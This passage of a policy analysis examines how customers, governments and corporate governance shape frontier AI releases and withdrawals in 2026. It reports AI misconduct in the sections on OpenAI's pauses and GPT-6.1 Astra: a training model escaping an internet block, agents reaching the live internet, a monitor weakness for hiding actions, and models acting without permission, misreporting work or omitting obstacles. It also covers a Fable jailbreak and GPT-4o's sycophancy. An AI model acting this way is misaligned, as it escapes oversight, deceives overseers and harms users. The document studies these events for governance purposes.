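Pressure for fewer refusals is harder to avoid. When a classifier blocks a request, the end user may think the product is broken and complain to the firm that made it. That firm then takes thousands of complaints to the model's developer at once, and it is a large enough customer to get a meeting. When Fable 5 launched, Dianne Penn of Anthropic told Axios that the company expected to divert fewer harmless requests as testing continued. Anthropic later changed the biology safeguards to cut false alarms substantially. It had already planned to loosen them, so the change doesn't prove that pressure from large customers caused it.

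Builders' complaints can also improve the safeguards. A firm that makes laboratory software can send the developer a hundred blocked requests and explain what each scientist was doing, which is better evidence than a complaint without examples. The developer could offer the firm looser settings if it agrees to report any misuse it discovers. The developer should decide based on how well the firm checks its users, regardless of the size of the account.

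Some of a developer's biggest customers also compete with it. Microsoft and Google resell Claude, but Microsoft's GitHub Copilot and Google's coding agent, Jules, compete with Claude Code. Such companies have leverage when they ask for better terms or an earlier date, because they can send their own customers elsewhere and the developer may depend on them for the machines that run the model.

### Cursor and the risk of losing a supplier

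Model developers also depend on the companies that build products on their models. Cursor's coding tool lets programmers choose among models from several developers, some of which sell rival tools. Fortune (2026) reports that in June 2026 SpaceX, which had already absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, was buying Cursor for $60 billion to compete with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. SpaceX said it had been training a model jointly with Cursor for months.

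SpaceX's purchase of Cursor closed on 14 August. On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and would provide no new ones before then. GPT-6 Astra came out six days later. OpenAI's contract let it cancel within a limited time after Cursor changed owners, and it gave the longest notice the contract provided for, 76 days.

In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms of service. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk took over, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI also cited its responsibility for how people use Astra, and said it relies on custom contracts with large partners to provide for "safety at scale".

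OpenAI had other reasons to want Cursor weakened. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the withdrawal turned model access into a competitive tool and strengthened Codex. Musk had also sued OpenAI for $150 billion and lost.

Programmers could still have used OpenAI's models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly and entering their own access keys. OpenAI would then have known who its customers were, but the models' answers would presumably still have passed through SpaceX's software. If OpenAI's main fear was that SpaceX would train its own models on those answers, this was a surprisingly large exception.

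The cutoff never happened. In *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI extended access on 12 November and announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December. Cursor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, now gets the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI credited technical progress by the two companies' teams and said the agreement included stronger protections on how its models and their outputs can be used.

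Neither company has disclosed the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that the promised protections are equally vague. It relays unconfirmed guesses from the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its own share listing and that SpaceX hoped to rent computing capacity to OpenAI.

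The protections may be good enough to answer OpenAI's original worry. If OpenAI can audit how SpaceX uses the models' outputs and cut off access when it finds a violation, it gained something useful by threatening to leave. If SpaceX only promised again to obey the terms, OpenAI is relying on the kind of promise it said in August it couldn't trust from SpaceX. Publishing the audit and suspension terms, without the prices, would let customers judge whether the protections are good enough.

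Before any dispute arises, a firm that builds on another company's model should find out whether the developer can cancel if the firm is sold, and measure how long it would take to switch to another model, including testing. If switching takes six months and the contract gives 76 days' notice, the firm needs a longer notice period or a second supplier. Cursor had other models to offer. OpenAI later dropped its deadline, but a small firm with no other supplier would have spent the autumn rebuilding its product to meet it.

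### Whether buyers choose models for safety

Some business buyers have limited their use of a model because of risks, mostly to themselves. Nvidia and Booz Allen restricted Anthropic's models for sensitive work because of the rule on storing data. Microsoft came closer to acting on broader safety concerns when it held back a full launch of xAI's Grok 4 in 2025 after its testers' findings, though it also had its own reputation to protect.

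Others have pushed for fewer safeguards. The US government stopped buying from Anthropic over restrictions the company wouldn't lift, and some programmers wanted to rely less on Claude because its classifiers interrupted them.

In their public comments on Fable 5, GitHub and IMC discussed its capabilities and reliability. Anthropic presumably wanted comments that would help sell the model, so the comments are poor evidence of everything the firms considered. Reliability is also partly a safety property, so a buyer who refuses an agent that sometimes deletes databases gives the developer a commercial reason to reduce reckless behaviour.

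Safeguards that protect strangers get less of this support. The refund firm gains nothing from a better biology classifier, and it loses a little each time the classifier interrupts a customer by mistake. It might care if its insurer asked about misuse, or if a court could hold it liable for what its users did. Until then, a developer can't expect many customers to choose its model because it strengthened these safeguards.

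## When a government decides who gets a model first

In June 2026 the US government twice took over part of a developer's release decision. It ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of Fable 5 three days after launch, and it had a say in which customers could use OpenAI's GPT-5.6 first. Both came within weeks of an executive order that offered developers a voluntary review.

### The order of 2 June

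OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let the US government test their models. In May 2026 they renegotiated those agreements, and Google, Microsoft and xAI signed similar ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department, ran the tests and had completed more than 40 assessments by then.

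The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the government a role in choosing early users. Officials had 60 days to design a framework for developers to ask whether a new model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified test of the model's hacking ability. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to select the "trusted partners" that get it early. The order says this part does not authorise the government to require a licence or permission before release.

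A May draft had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Under the order, the 30 days end on the date when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". News reports usually describe them as a period before public release, which comes later. If M's developer gave the government the full 30 days and then ran a four-week preview for partners, the public would get M 58 days after the government did.

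### Fable 5 goes offline

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic had to comply because the directive was an export control, a legal restriction on supplying technology to foreigners. The order came after Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass some of Fable's safeguards.

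Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality on the spot, so it switched off both models for everybody.

Firms that had started using Fable lost it that evening without notice. Anthropic's other models kept working, so most could go back to the one they had used the week before. Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few firms had probably rebuilt a product around it. Early partners that had tested it for weeks and planned their own launches probably had more to undo.

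If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, a bank in London would still have lost access to Fable, and a company in Texas would have had to restrict its staff's access by nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need nationality-based access controls. Customers would do most of the work because they know their own users.

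On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a group of American organisations. Fable, the version with more safeguards, stayed off. That order is less surprising given that the organisations using Mythos were few and known to Anthropic, while Fable had many users Anthropic didn't know. The foreign members of Project Glasswing were still waiting for access on 30 June.

The government lifted the controls that day, and Fable returned on 1 July, after about 18 days, on slightly different terms. Customers who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait until Anthropic could re-enable it there. Subscribers on most paid plans could spend up to half their weekly allowance on Fable until 7 July, and then had to buy credits. The new classifier also flagged harmless coding requests more often, so firms that had tested Fable in June needed to test it again.

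Anthropic made several promises to the government at the same time. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it would give officials expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, assign its own engineers to work with them, and supply computing power for their tests. Anthropic presents these promises as an extension of earlier cooperation. They may be, but its best model had just been off the market, so it wasn't in a strong position to refuse.

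### GPT-5.6 and its first 20 customers

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before launch, and Sam Altman had discussed it at the White House in early June. The company thought it might have to stagger the release but didn't expect the government to approve each customer and limit the launch to around 20 partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

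The limited preview began on 26 June. OpenAI said it was acting at the government's request and had told officials about the partners' participation. It didn't name the partners. An Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, described them as approved by the administration.

The administration had lifted the restrictions by 8 July, and the public got GPT-5.6 the next day. OpenAI said it had received approval from the government's leadership, Fortune (2026) reports. A White House official disputed this, saying OpenAI hadn't needed permission, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

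Both accounts can be true in a narrow sense. The executive order disclaims any power to license models, so legally there was nothing to approve. But OpenAI was deciding whether to cooperate two weeks after the government forced its main competitor to withdraw a model. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) predicted that participation would become nearly mandatory in practice, because a developer that declined would risk damage to its reputation and closer scrutiny on national security grounds.

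### The case for stepping in

The administration's case begins with Anthropic's own warning in the spring that criminals could misuse Mythos. David Sacks, who co-leads President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, said that Dario Amodei had come to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". A government that hears this from a model's developer has good reason to examine the next model before millions of people can use it. The order also links early access to protecting critical infrastructure, so that its operators can find and repair flaws before attackers have the same tools.

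This is a better argument for the review than for the directive on Fable. Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It also says other public models could do what the evidence showed Fable doing.

People with less at stake than Anthropic also thought it should get its model back. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford and a former security chief at Facebook, said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry believes" the directive had a factual basis. He had read an analysis of the research behind it and found no risk that other public models, including Chinese ones, didn't also pose. According to Anthropic, the government's own researchers at CAISI tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, although the old ones had just failed to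 satisfy the rest of the government.

Officials may have had intelligence that they couldn't publish, but they needed to show the evidence to Anthropic at least, because a company can't fix a fault that nobody describes to it.

The two sides also disagreed about how serious a jailbreak has to be to justify a recall. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough, developers would have to stop releasing frontier models, because nobody knows how to block every jailbreak. An official could reply that the same gap in the safeguards matters more when the model is more capable.

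Anthropic partly accepts that reply in its own proposal for the industry, which would score each jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak in June would have scored low on the first two. An official might have scored it higher, but the official and Anthropic would at least have been arguing about the same four criteria.

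### Objections to how the government did it

When the preview began, OpenAI objected to the government's part in deciding who got access, saying that this way of granting access shouldn't become "the long-term default". It argued that the process keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders. OpenAI had an interest in saying this because it was losing sales. Still, the point about defenders is hard to answer, because a hospital that wasn't among the 20 partners had to wait for a model that might have found flaws in its software.

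Others welcomed outside review but wanted rules for it. Anthropic protested against the directive but said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, complained that the administration was deciding "company by company" who got the newest model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). She has co-sponsored a bill that would give the job to a civilian agency.

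Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank, wants less government involvement. He called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). His objection would still apply if Congress passed Trahan's bill, since published rules can also delay a release.

### Effects on timing, testing and competition

The directive kept Fable off the market for about 18 days, and only a small group of partners could use GPT-5.6 for 13 days. At $130 million a week, the invented figure used earlier for the cost of delay, Fable's 18 days would cost about $334 million and GPT-5.6's 13 days about $241 million. A recall costs more than a delay of the same length, because customers have already changed their systems to use the model and have to change them back.

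Early government access didn't protect Fable from a recall. Anthropic says US officials helped test the safeguards in the weeks before launch. The executive order doesn't exempt a model that completes the 30 days from later export controls, so a developer can give up a month of sales and still have to withdraw the model.

It is harder to say whether the models became safer. Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" after talks with the administration, and he called the government's technical capabilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Without a list of the changes, outsiders can't tell whether they affected the safeguards or only the order in which customers got access.

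For Fable, the main visible change is the new classifier. Anthropic says the technique it blocks had only unlocked routine defensive work. If so, customers got more false alarms and very little added safety, though they did gain some protection if the government was right about the danger. Anthropic also set up a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock and a programme through which outside researchers can submit them. These measures will probably do more good than switching off the model for 18 days did, and neither required a shutdown.

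Early access affected competition because about 20 customers could use GPT-5.6 up to 13 days before their rivals. A security company that Anthropic turns down for Mythos can apply to OpenAI, but if the government decides who gets both companies' models, a firm it excludes has no other supplier to try. That firm also needs to know why it was excluded, and there was no published rule to consult.

Other developers gained a little time. Meta and SpaceXAI both released updated models in the week that GPT-5.6 became public, and the makers of Chinese models did not face the same wait. In *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, the lawyers Hayes, Jolson and colleagues (2026) say that firms that buy models face a new risk, because a review could delay a capability they had been counting on to get ahead of their competitors.

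### The framework since August

The administration finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August, and on 4 August White House staff walked invited companies through it. They didn't plan to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would get the details, and that it was unclear who the trusted partners were or whether they could include foreign governments.

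Outsiders know about the framework only through leaks. According to Nolan, it reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and present national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing told her that neither condition was clearly defined. Developers are supposed to submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch. During the review, the model stays in a secure environment that logs access, and the developer's own staff may face limits on using it.

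Under that last rule, the review could slow a developer's research as well as its sales. But the rule would also limit the kind of internal use that led to OpenAI's trouble at Hugging Face.

Models that anyone can download appear to fall outside the framework. Their makers avoid a delay, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that the government has reviewed. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports their argument that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

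The hacking test may need to stay secret, since a developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them. It is much harder to see why the public shouldn't know how long a review lasts or how a firm becomes a trusted partner. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

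The secrecy makes it hard to judge how the framework has worked for particular models. Google said on 21 July, before the framework was finished, that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model ahead of release. GPT-6 Astra reached its first customers on 3 September, 30 days after the White House meeting. A full-length review would therefore have had to start by the day of that meeting, when companies were going over the new rules. OpenAI may have started earlier under its existing agreement, or the review may have been shorter.

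Astra's rollout was also faster than GPT-5.6's. It went from selected organisations to all the main paid plans in four days, so the government can't have asked for a repeat of GPT-5.6's two weeks with about 20 customers.

Outsiders depend on what developers choose to disclose about Gemini 4 and later models such as Fable 5.2. CAISI had stopped publishing its model reports by August, when members of Congress began asking why. By November it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but no permanent director, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Two former officials said that its leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. That is very little money for testing every frontier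 model in 30 days, and it leaves the center poorly placed to tell a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars to wait.

The administration has since put more emphasis on the developers' own controls. Six companies signed a voluntary accord in September. On 3 December they agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. An auditor could find a fault that a 30-day review missed, but the company chooses and pays the auditor.

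### What the law counts as a release

A developer may call something a preview when the law already treats it as a release, and some legal duties begin at release.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires a developer to publish a report on a new frontier model by the time it deploys the model. The law defines deploying as making a frontier model available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", unless the developer does so "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) argues that how California applies the law will have consequences elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

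The EU's AI Act defines "placing on the market" as "the first making available" of a model on the EU market. Making a model available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, "whether in return for payment or free of charge".

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, counts a model as deployed once the developer makes it "foreseeably available to one or more third parties". It also has exceptions for developing and evaluating models. In 2026, before the act was due to take effect, the state amended it to be much closer to California's law.

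Suppose M's developer charges 50 firms $100,000 each for a six-week preview. One firm is French and the others are American, including several in New York. All of them can use M in their business and promise to report any faults they find.

In California, this counts as a deployment from the first day. The firms are paying a combined $5 million mainly to use M, and their fault reports are a side benefit. If the contract only let them test M, the exception would probably apply, even if the developer charged a fee. But companies rarely pay $100,000 to do someone else's testing, so a regulator might take the fee as a sign that they wanted the model for something else.

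Under the EU law, giving the French firm access is enough to place M on the market, even if the preview is free. The developer might avoid this by leaving the French firm out, provided that none of the American firms sold a product built on M in Europe. European firms could therefore miss an early preview for reasons unrelated to how risky they are.

The answer is the same under New York's 2025 text as under California's law, and probably under the amended act too, though a developer would need to check the final wording.

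| Rule | What counts | 50 firms pay to use M | The same firms only test M |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Making the model available to a third party | Deployed | Probably not deployed |
| EU AI Act | First commercial supply on the EU market | On the market, because of the French firm | Probably not on the market yet |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025 text) | Making the model foreseeably available to a third party | Deployed | Probably not deployed |
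| Executive order of June 2026 | Planned release to trusted partners | A voluntary review would come before the preview | The same, if the firms count as trusted partners |

A preview therefore doesn't give a developer more time to write its safety report. On this reading, OpenAI deployed GPT-5.6 in California on 26 June, when the model had about 20 customers, unless those customers were mainly evaluating it. The law has no exception for a preview that the federal government asked for.

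## Holding back or withdrawing a model that customers want

Governments seldom stop a release. Usually the developer has to do it, with customers waiting and a rival about to launch something similar.

If M fails its review, its developer can delay it or release it with the dangerous abilities blocked. If a problem appears after M is on sale, the developer can return customers to the previous version, replace M with a repaired model, or retire it.

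| Choice | What customers lose | What the developer loses | What has to be ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | The improvement, and any launch they planned around it | New sales, while its computers still cost money | A launch date that openly depends on the tests |
| Release with less capability | The blocked abilities, and some harmless work that looks similar | Sales to customers who need those abilities | A tested block, and a way for vetted users to apply |
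| Roll back | Anything that works only on the new version | Some reputation and engineering time | The old version, on enough computers to serve everyone |
| Replace | Time to retest their products | Another round of training and review | A new model that passes the test the old one failed |
| Retire | A model they may have relied on for years | Customers who leave instead of switching | Notice, a substitute and help with moving |

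Advance notice protects customers from suddenly losing a model, but it also keeps a harmful model running. Suppose a model has 10 million users and a flaw that seriously harms one in 100,000 of them each week. If the developer has promised everyone 90 days' notice and use doesn't fall until the last day, the flaw harms about 1,290 people. If the developer closes the model to new customers at once and use falls steadily to zero over the same period, it harms about 640. Switching the model off immediately would prevent all of this harm, but a hospital whose booking system runs on the model would lose that system. A contract should therefore require long notice for an ordinary retirement and none for an emergency, and the hospital should test a second model in advance.

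M's chief executive approves the release. Somebody else should be able to stop it, preferably a named person whose pay doesn't depend on the launch, with a deputy for when that person is unavailable.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

OpenAI paused work on its models twice in the late summer of 2026. The first pause followed the July breach at Hugging Face and, separately, early tests of the unreleased Astra model. On 7 August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking. According to a White House official in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had voluntarily told the government about the delay.

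OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that for two weeks the company did no reinforcement learning (a late stage of training that rewards a model for good results) on its latest models intended for release. The company also held back its largest planned training run, which it still hadn't started when it published this account on 18 August. Other research resumed one job at a time as each met stricter security rules, with priority given to safety research.

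Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause as the first time OpenAI had stopped any development over safety. The company's safety framework had committed it to pausing at the Critical level, and it paused when it only suspected that Astra had reached it. This is a good argument for writing such a rule down years before anyone wants to break it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is now rewriting the framework, so it matters whether the new version keeps the commitment.

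OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. Some of the cost is permanent, because the new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Customers probably noticed very little, since Astra went on sale on 3 September.

The second pause began on 20 September. A research model in training got round a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

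That is slower than OpenAI's rules seem to require. In August, OpenAI said it would page its safety, security and research teams about a likely breach of a critical security boundary. It expected those teams to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If the September alert counted as such a breach, they were about two hours late.

The rule is sensible. Suppose pausing a run for an hour costs $200,000 and, if the alarm is real, prevents an escape that would cost $50 million. Pausing is then worth it whenever the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 0.4%, so staff who wait until they are fairly sure will wait far too long.

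This time OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and stopped using them internally with tools. The pause lasted 11 days, until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted research environments, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. It fixed those flaws before it resumed.

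Outsiders largely had to trust OpenAI's account of the repairs. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. The day before the announcement, METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, had reported weaknesses from a separate review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

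### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In tests the model sometimes carried on with a task without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

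Jain described a trade-off. Earlier models had tended to give up on hard tasks, and the new one was more persistent, but a more persistent model may also continue past the point where its permission ends. Because the fault was tied to the persistence OpenAI wanted to sell, the decision is more impressive than shelving a model that was simply bad.

The news also came at an awkward time, the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference and the same day Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5. But caution also served OpenAI's own interests. Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop it from releasing new models without outside safety checks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. Launching a deceptive model that month would have strengthened his case.

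OpenAI limited the loss by still releasing GPT-6.1 Sol, from its line of everyday models, keeping GPT-6 Astra available for customers who wanted something stronger, and retaining the underlying model behind GPT-6.1 Astra for further training. At the invented $130 million a week used earlier, waiting from a planned October launch until the successor arrived on 17 November would cost between $316 million and $873 million, depending on the launch day. The true loss was probably lower, because GPT-6 Astra was still earning money.

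The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was a better deal for customers. It costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a fifth less than GPT-6 Astra cost at launch. Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that, according to OpenAI, it scored 5.2 points higher on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. Plus, Pro and Enterprise customers got it on the first day.

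It is harder to tell whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that 6.1 missed. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception". According to the card's summary of results, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI had held back 6.1 partly because of how it reported its work, then released a successor that was worse than GPT-6 in one aspect of such reporting.

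The decline may be small, and 6.2 may still be far more honest than 6.1. To find out, outsiders would need all three models' scores on the same tests and the score OpenAI requires for release. thezvi is more pessimistic and argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because 6.2 also shows more signs of knowing when it is being tested and is better at evading some monitoring.

### Smaller pauses at Anthropic and Meta

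After the Hugging Face disclosure, Anthropic found that its models had also broken into real organisations' systems during tests. On 31 August it said it had halted outside hacking evaluations and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It launched Fable 5.1 the next day, so customers saw no commercial effect from the pause, though it may have delayed later models.

Meta's example is less detailed. In mid-September its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, mentioned that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, while suggesting that the industry didn't need to slow down together. Because he cited the delay while making that argument, others would need dates and test results to learn much from it.

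Withdrawing a model that people use every day is much harder than stopping something customers don't yet have, which is what the developer did in most of these cases. The research pauses lasted days or weeks, and even GPT-6.1 Astra had no users when it was withdrawn.

### GPT-4o is rolled back, removed, restored and retired

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with whatever they said. Users posted examples of it praising absurd business plans and congratulating someone for stopping their medication. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April and finished in about a day.

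OpenAI could withdraw the new version that quickly because the old one was still available and customers had used the new one for less than a week. In May, OpenAI admitted that some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off before launch, but it went ahead because automated tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the new version. It had no specific test for sycophancy, and a trial that measures whether people like an answer will not catch a model that tells people what they like to hear. OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat such problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

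On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day, with no notice. It did this because it thought the new model was better and wanted to spare people a confusing menu, not because of safety concerns. Many users objected, some because their work depended on the old model's behavior and others because they had come to treat it as a friend. Within about a day Sam Altman promised to bring it back for paying subscribers, and he later said that OpenAI would give plenty of notice if it ever retired the model.

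Paying users therefore kept a model that free users lost. Some of OpenAI's critics thought the warmth people missed was related to the flattery OpenAI had tried to reduce. If they were right, keeping the model for paying users was an uncomfortable result. The customers most upset by a withdrawal may include those most at risk from continuing to use the model. Several families have since sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o encouraged their relatives to kill themselves, and OpenAI disputes that it was responsible.

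On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that was hundreds of thousands of people. People protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the removal.

OpenAI might have retired GPT-4o in August 2025 with less trouble if it had announced the date two months ahead and let people try GPT-5 alongside the old model. Deciding beforehand how to respond to protests would also have helped. Restoring a model after a day of complaints teaches customers that complaining works, which is dangerous if the next withdrawal is for safety rather than a routine change to the product lineup.

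### When a rival lowers the standard

OpenAI and Anthropic both have safety rules that take competitors' actions into account. OpenAI changed its rules in April 2025 to allow it to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks have actually changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

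The reasoning is that a safeguard does little good if everyone it blocks can use another company's model instead. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, replied that competitive pressure really governed its decisions.

Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of 1,000 attempts at serious misuse a month, and a rival releases an equally capable model that stops 60%. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they stop only 61% and still be more protective than the rival. It would then let through 390 attempts a month instead of 50. If 80% of the extra 340 would have succeeded on the rival's model anyway, the change adds 68 successful attempts a month. Whether that is a "meaningful" increase depends on what the attempts were for, and OpenAI makes that judgement itself while it is losing customers to the rival. Publishing the 80% estimate would help, because outsiders could then challenge it.

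Anthropic's change went further. Its earlier safety framework committed it to pausing if its safeguards were inadequate for its models, whatever other developers did, but the February 2026 version dropped that commitment. Anthropic now plans to delay development if it has a significant lead and thinks there is a significant risk of catastrophe. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

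This argument has some merit, and the race model described earlier partly supports it, since a leader with a big advantage can take more precautions. But the pledge now stops applying when the race is close, which is when developers are most tempted to neglect safety. In a close race, each company can also conclude that it isn't the one in the lead. Chris Painter of METR worried that without fixed thresholds, the danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

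Both companies have still paused under looser rules. Anthropic paused its training environments six months after dropping the pledge, and OpenAI paused twice with its competitor clause in place. But outsiders can rely less on them to pause, because a developer with a conditional promise can say that the condition didn't apply, whereas one that breaks a firm promise has to explain itself.

### Who can say no at Anthropic

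Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The offering raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in an initial public offering. Hindustan Times quotes Dario Amodei promising that day that Anthropic would not bend to "business or political pressure", and the new shareholders have little power to make him break that promise.

Anthropic created five classes of shares and sold only one to the public, as Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The seven co-founders jointly hold one special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Each co-founder has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so if they decide by simple majority, four of them can outvote all other shareholders combined on those matters.

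They don't control the board, though. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The founders choose the other three through their special share.

In principle, then, the trust can force a change of direction, but this would be a slow way to stop M. The trust can't dismiss the chief executive itself because it acts only by electing and removing directors, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. The trustees would have to hear about the problem, persuade their four directors or replace them, and wait for the new board to act, whereas Astra's whole rollout took four days.

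thezvi also reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. He considers the trust a good body for governing a company but not one designed for AI safety. The employees vote through a special class of share, which they get almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. That gives more say to people who have given up personal gain, although their chosen charities still do better when the share price rises.

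KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* names the members of the board's safety and risk committee as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. Narasimhan has experience waiting years for test results on a product that patients want. The committee's usefulness depends on whether it can halt a launch by itself and how soon staff must tell it about a bad result.

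Public shareholders can't vote the founders out, but the share price still affects the founders' wealth. Each holds between 241 and 245 million ordinary shares, counting some options, worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83. A 10% fall would cost each founder about $2 billion. They have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens their incentive to protect the share price but doesn't remove it.

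The pressure on staff is tied to when they can sell their shares. Most existing holders must wait up to 180 days, which would be mid-May 2027, although employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. If a model fails its review that April, many of the people who know about it will be weeks away from being able to sell most of their shares. News of the failure could also move the share price, so Anthropic's lawyers may want fewer people to know, while safety staff would want more. The company should decide now who would be told.

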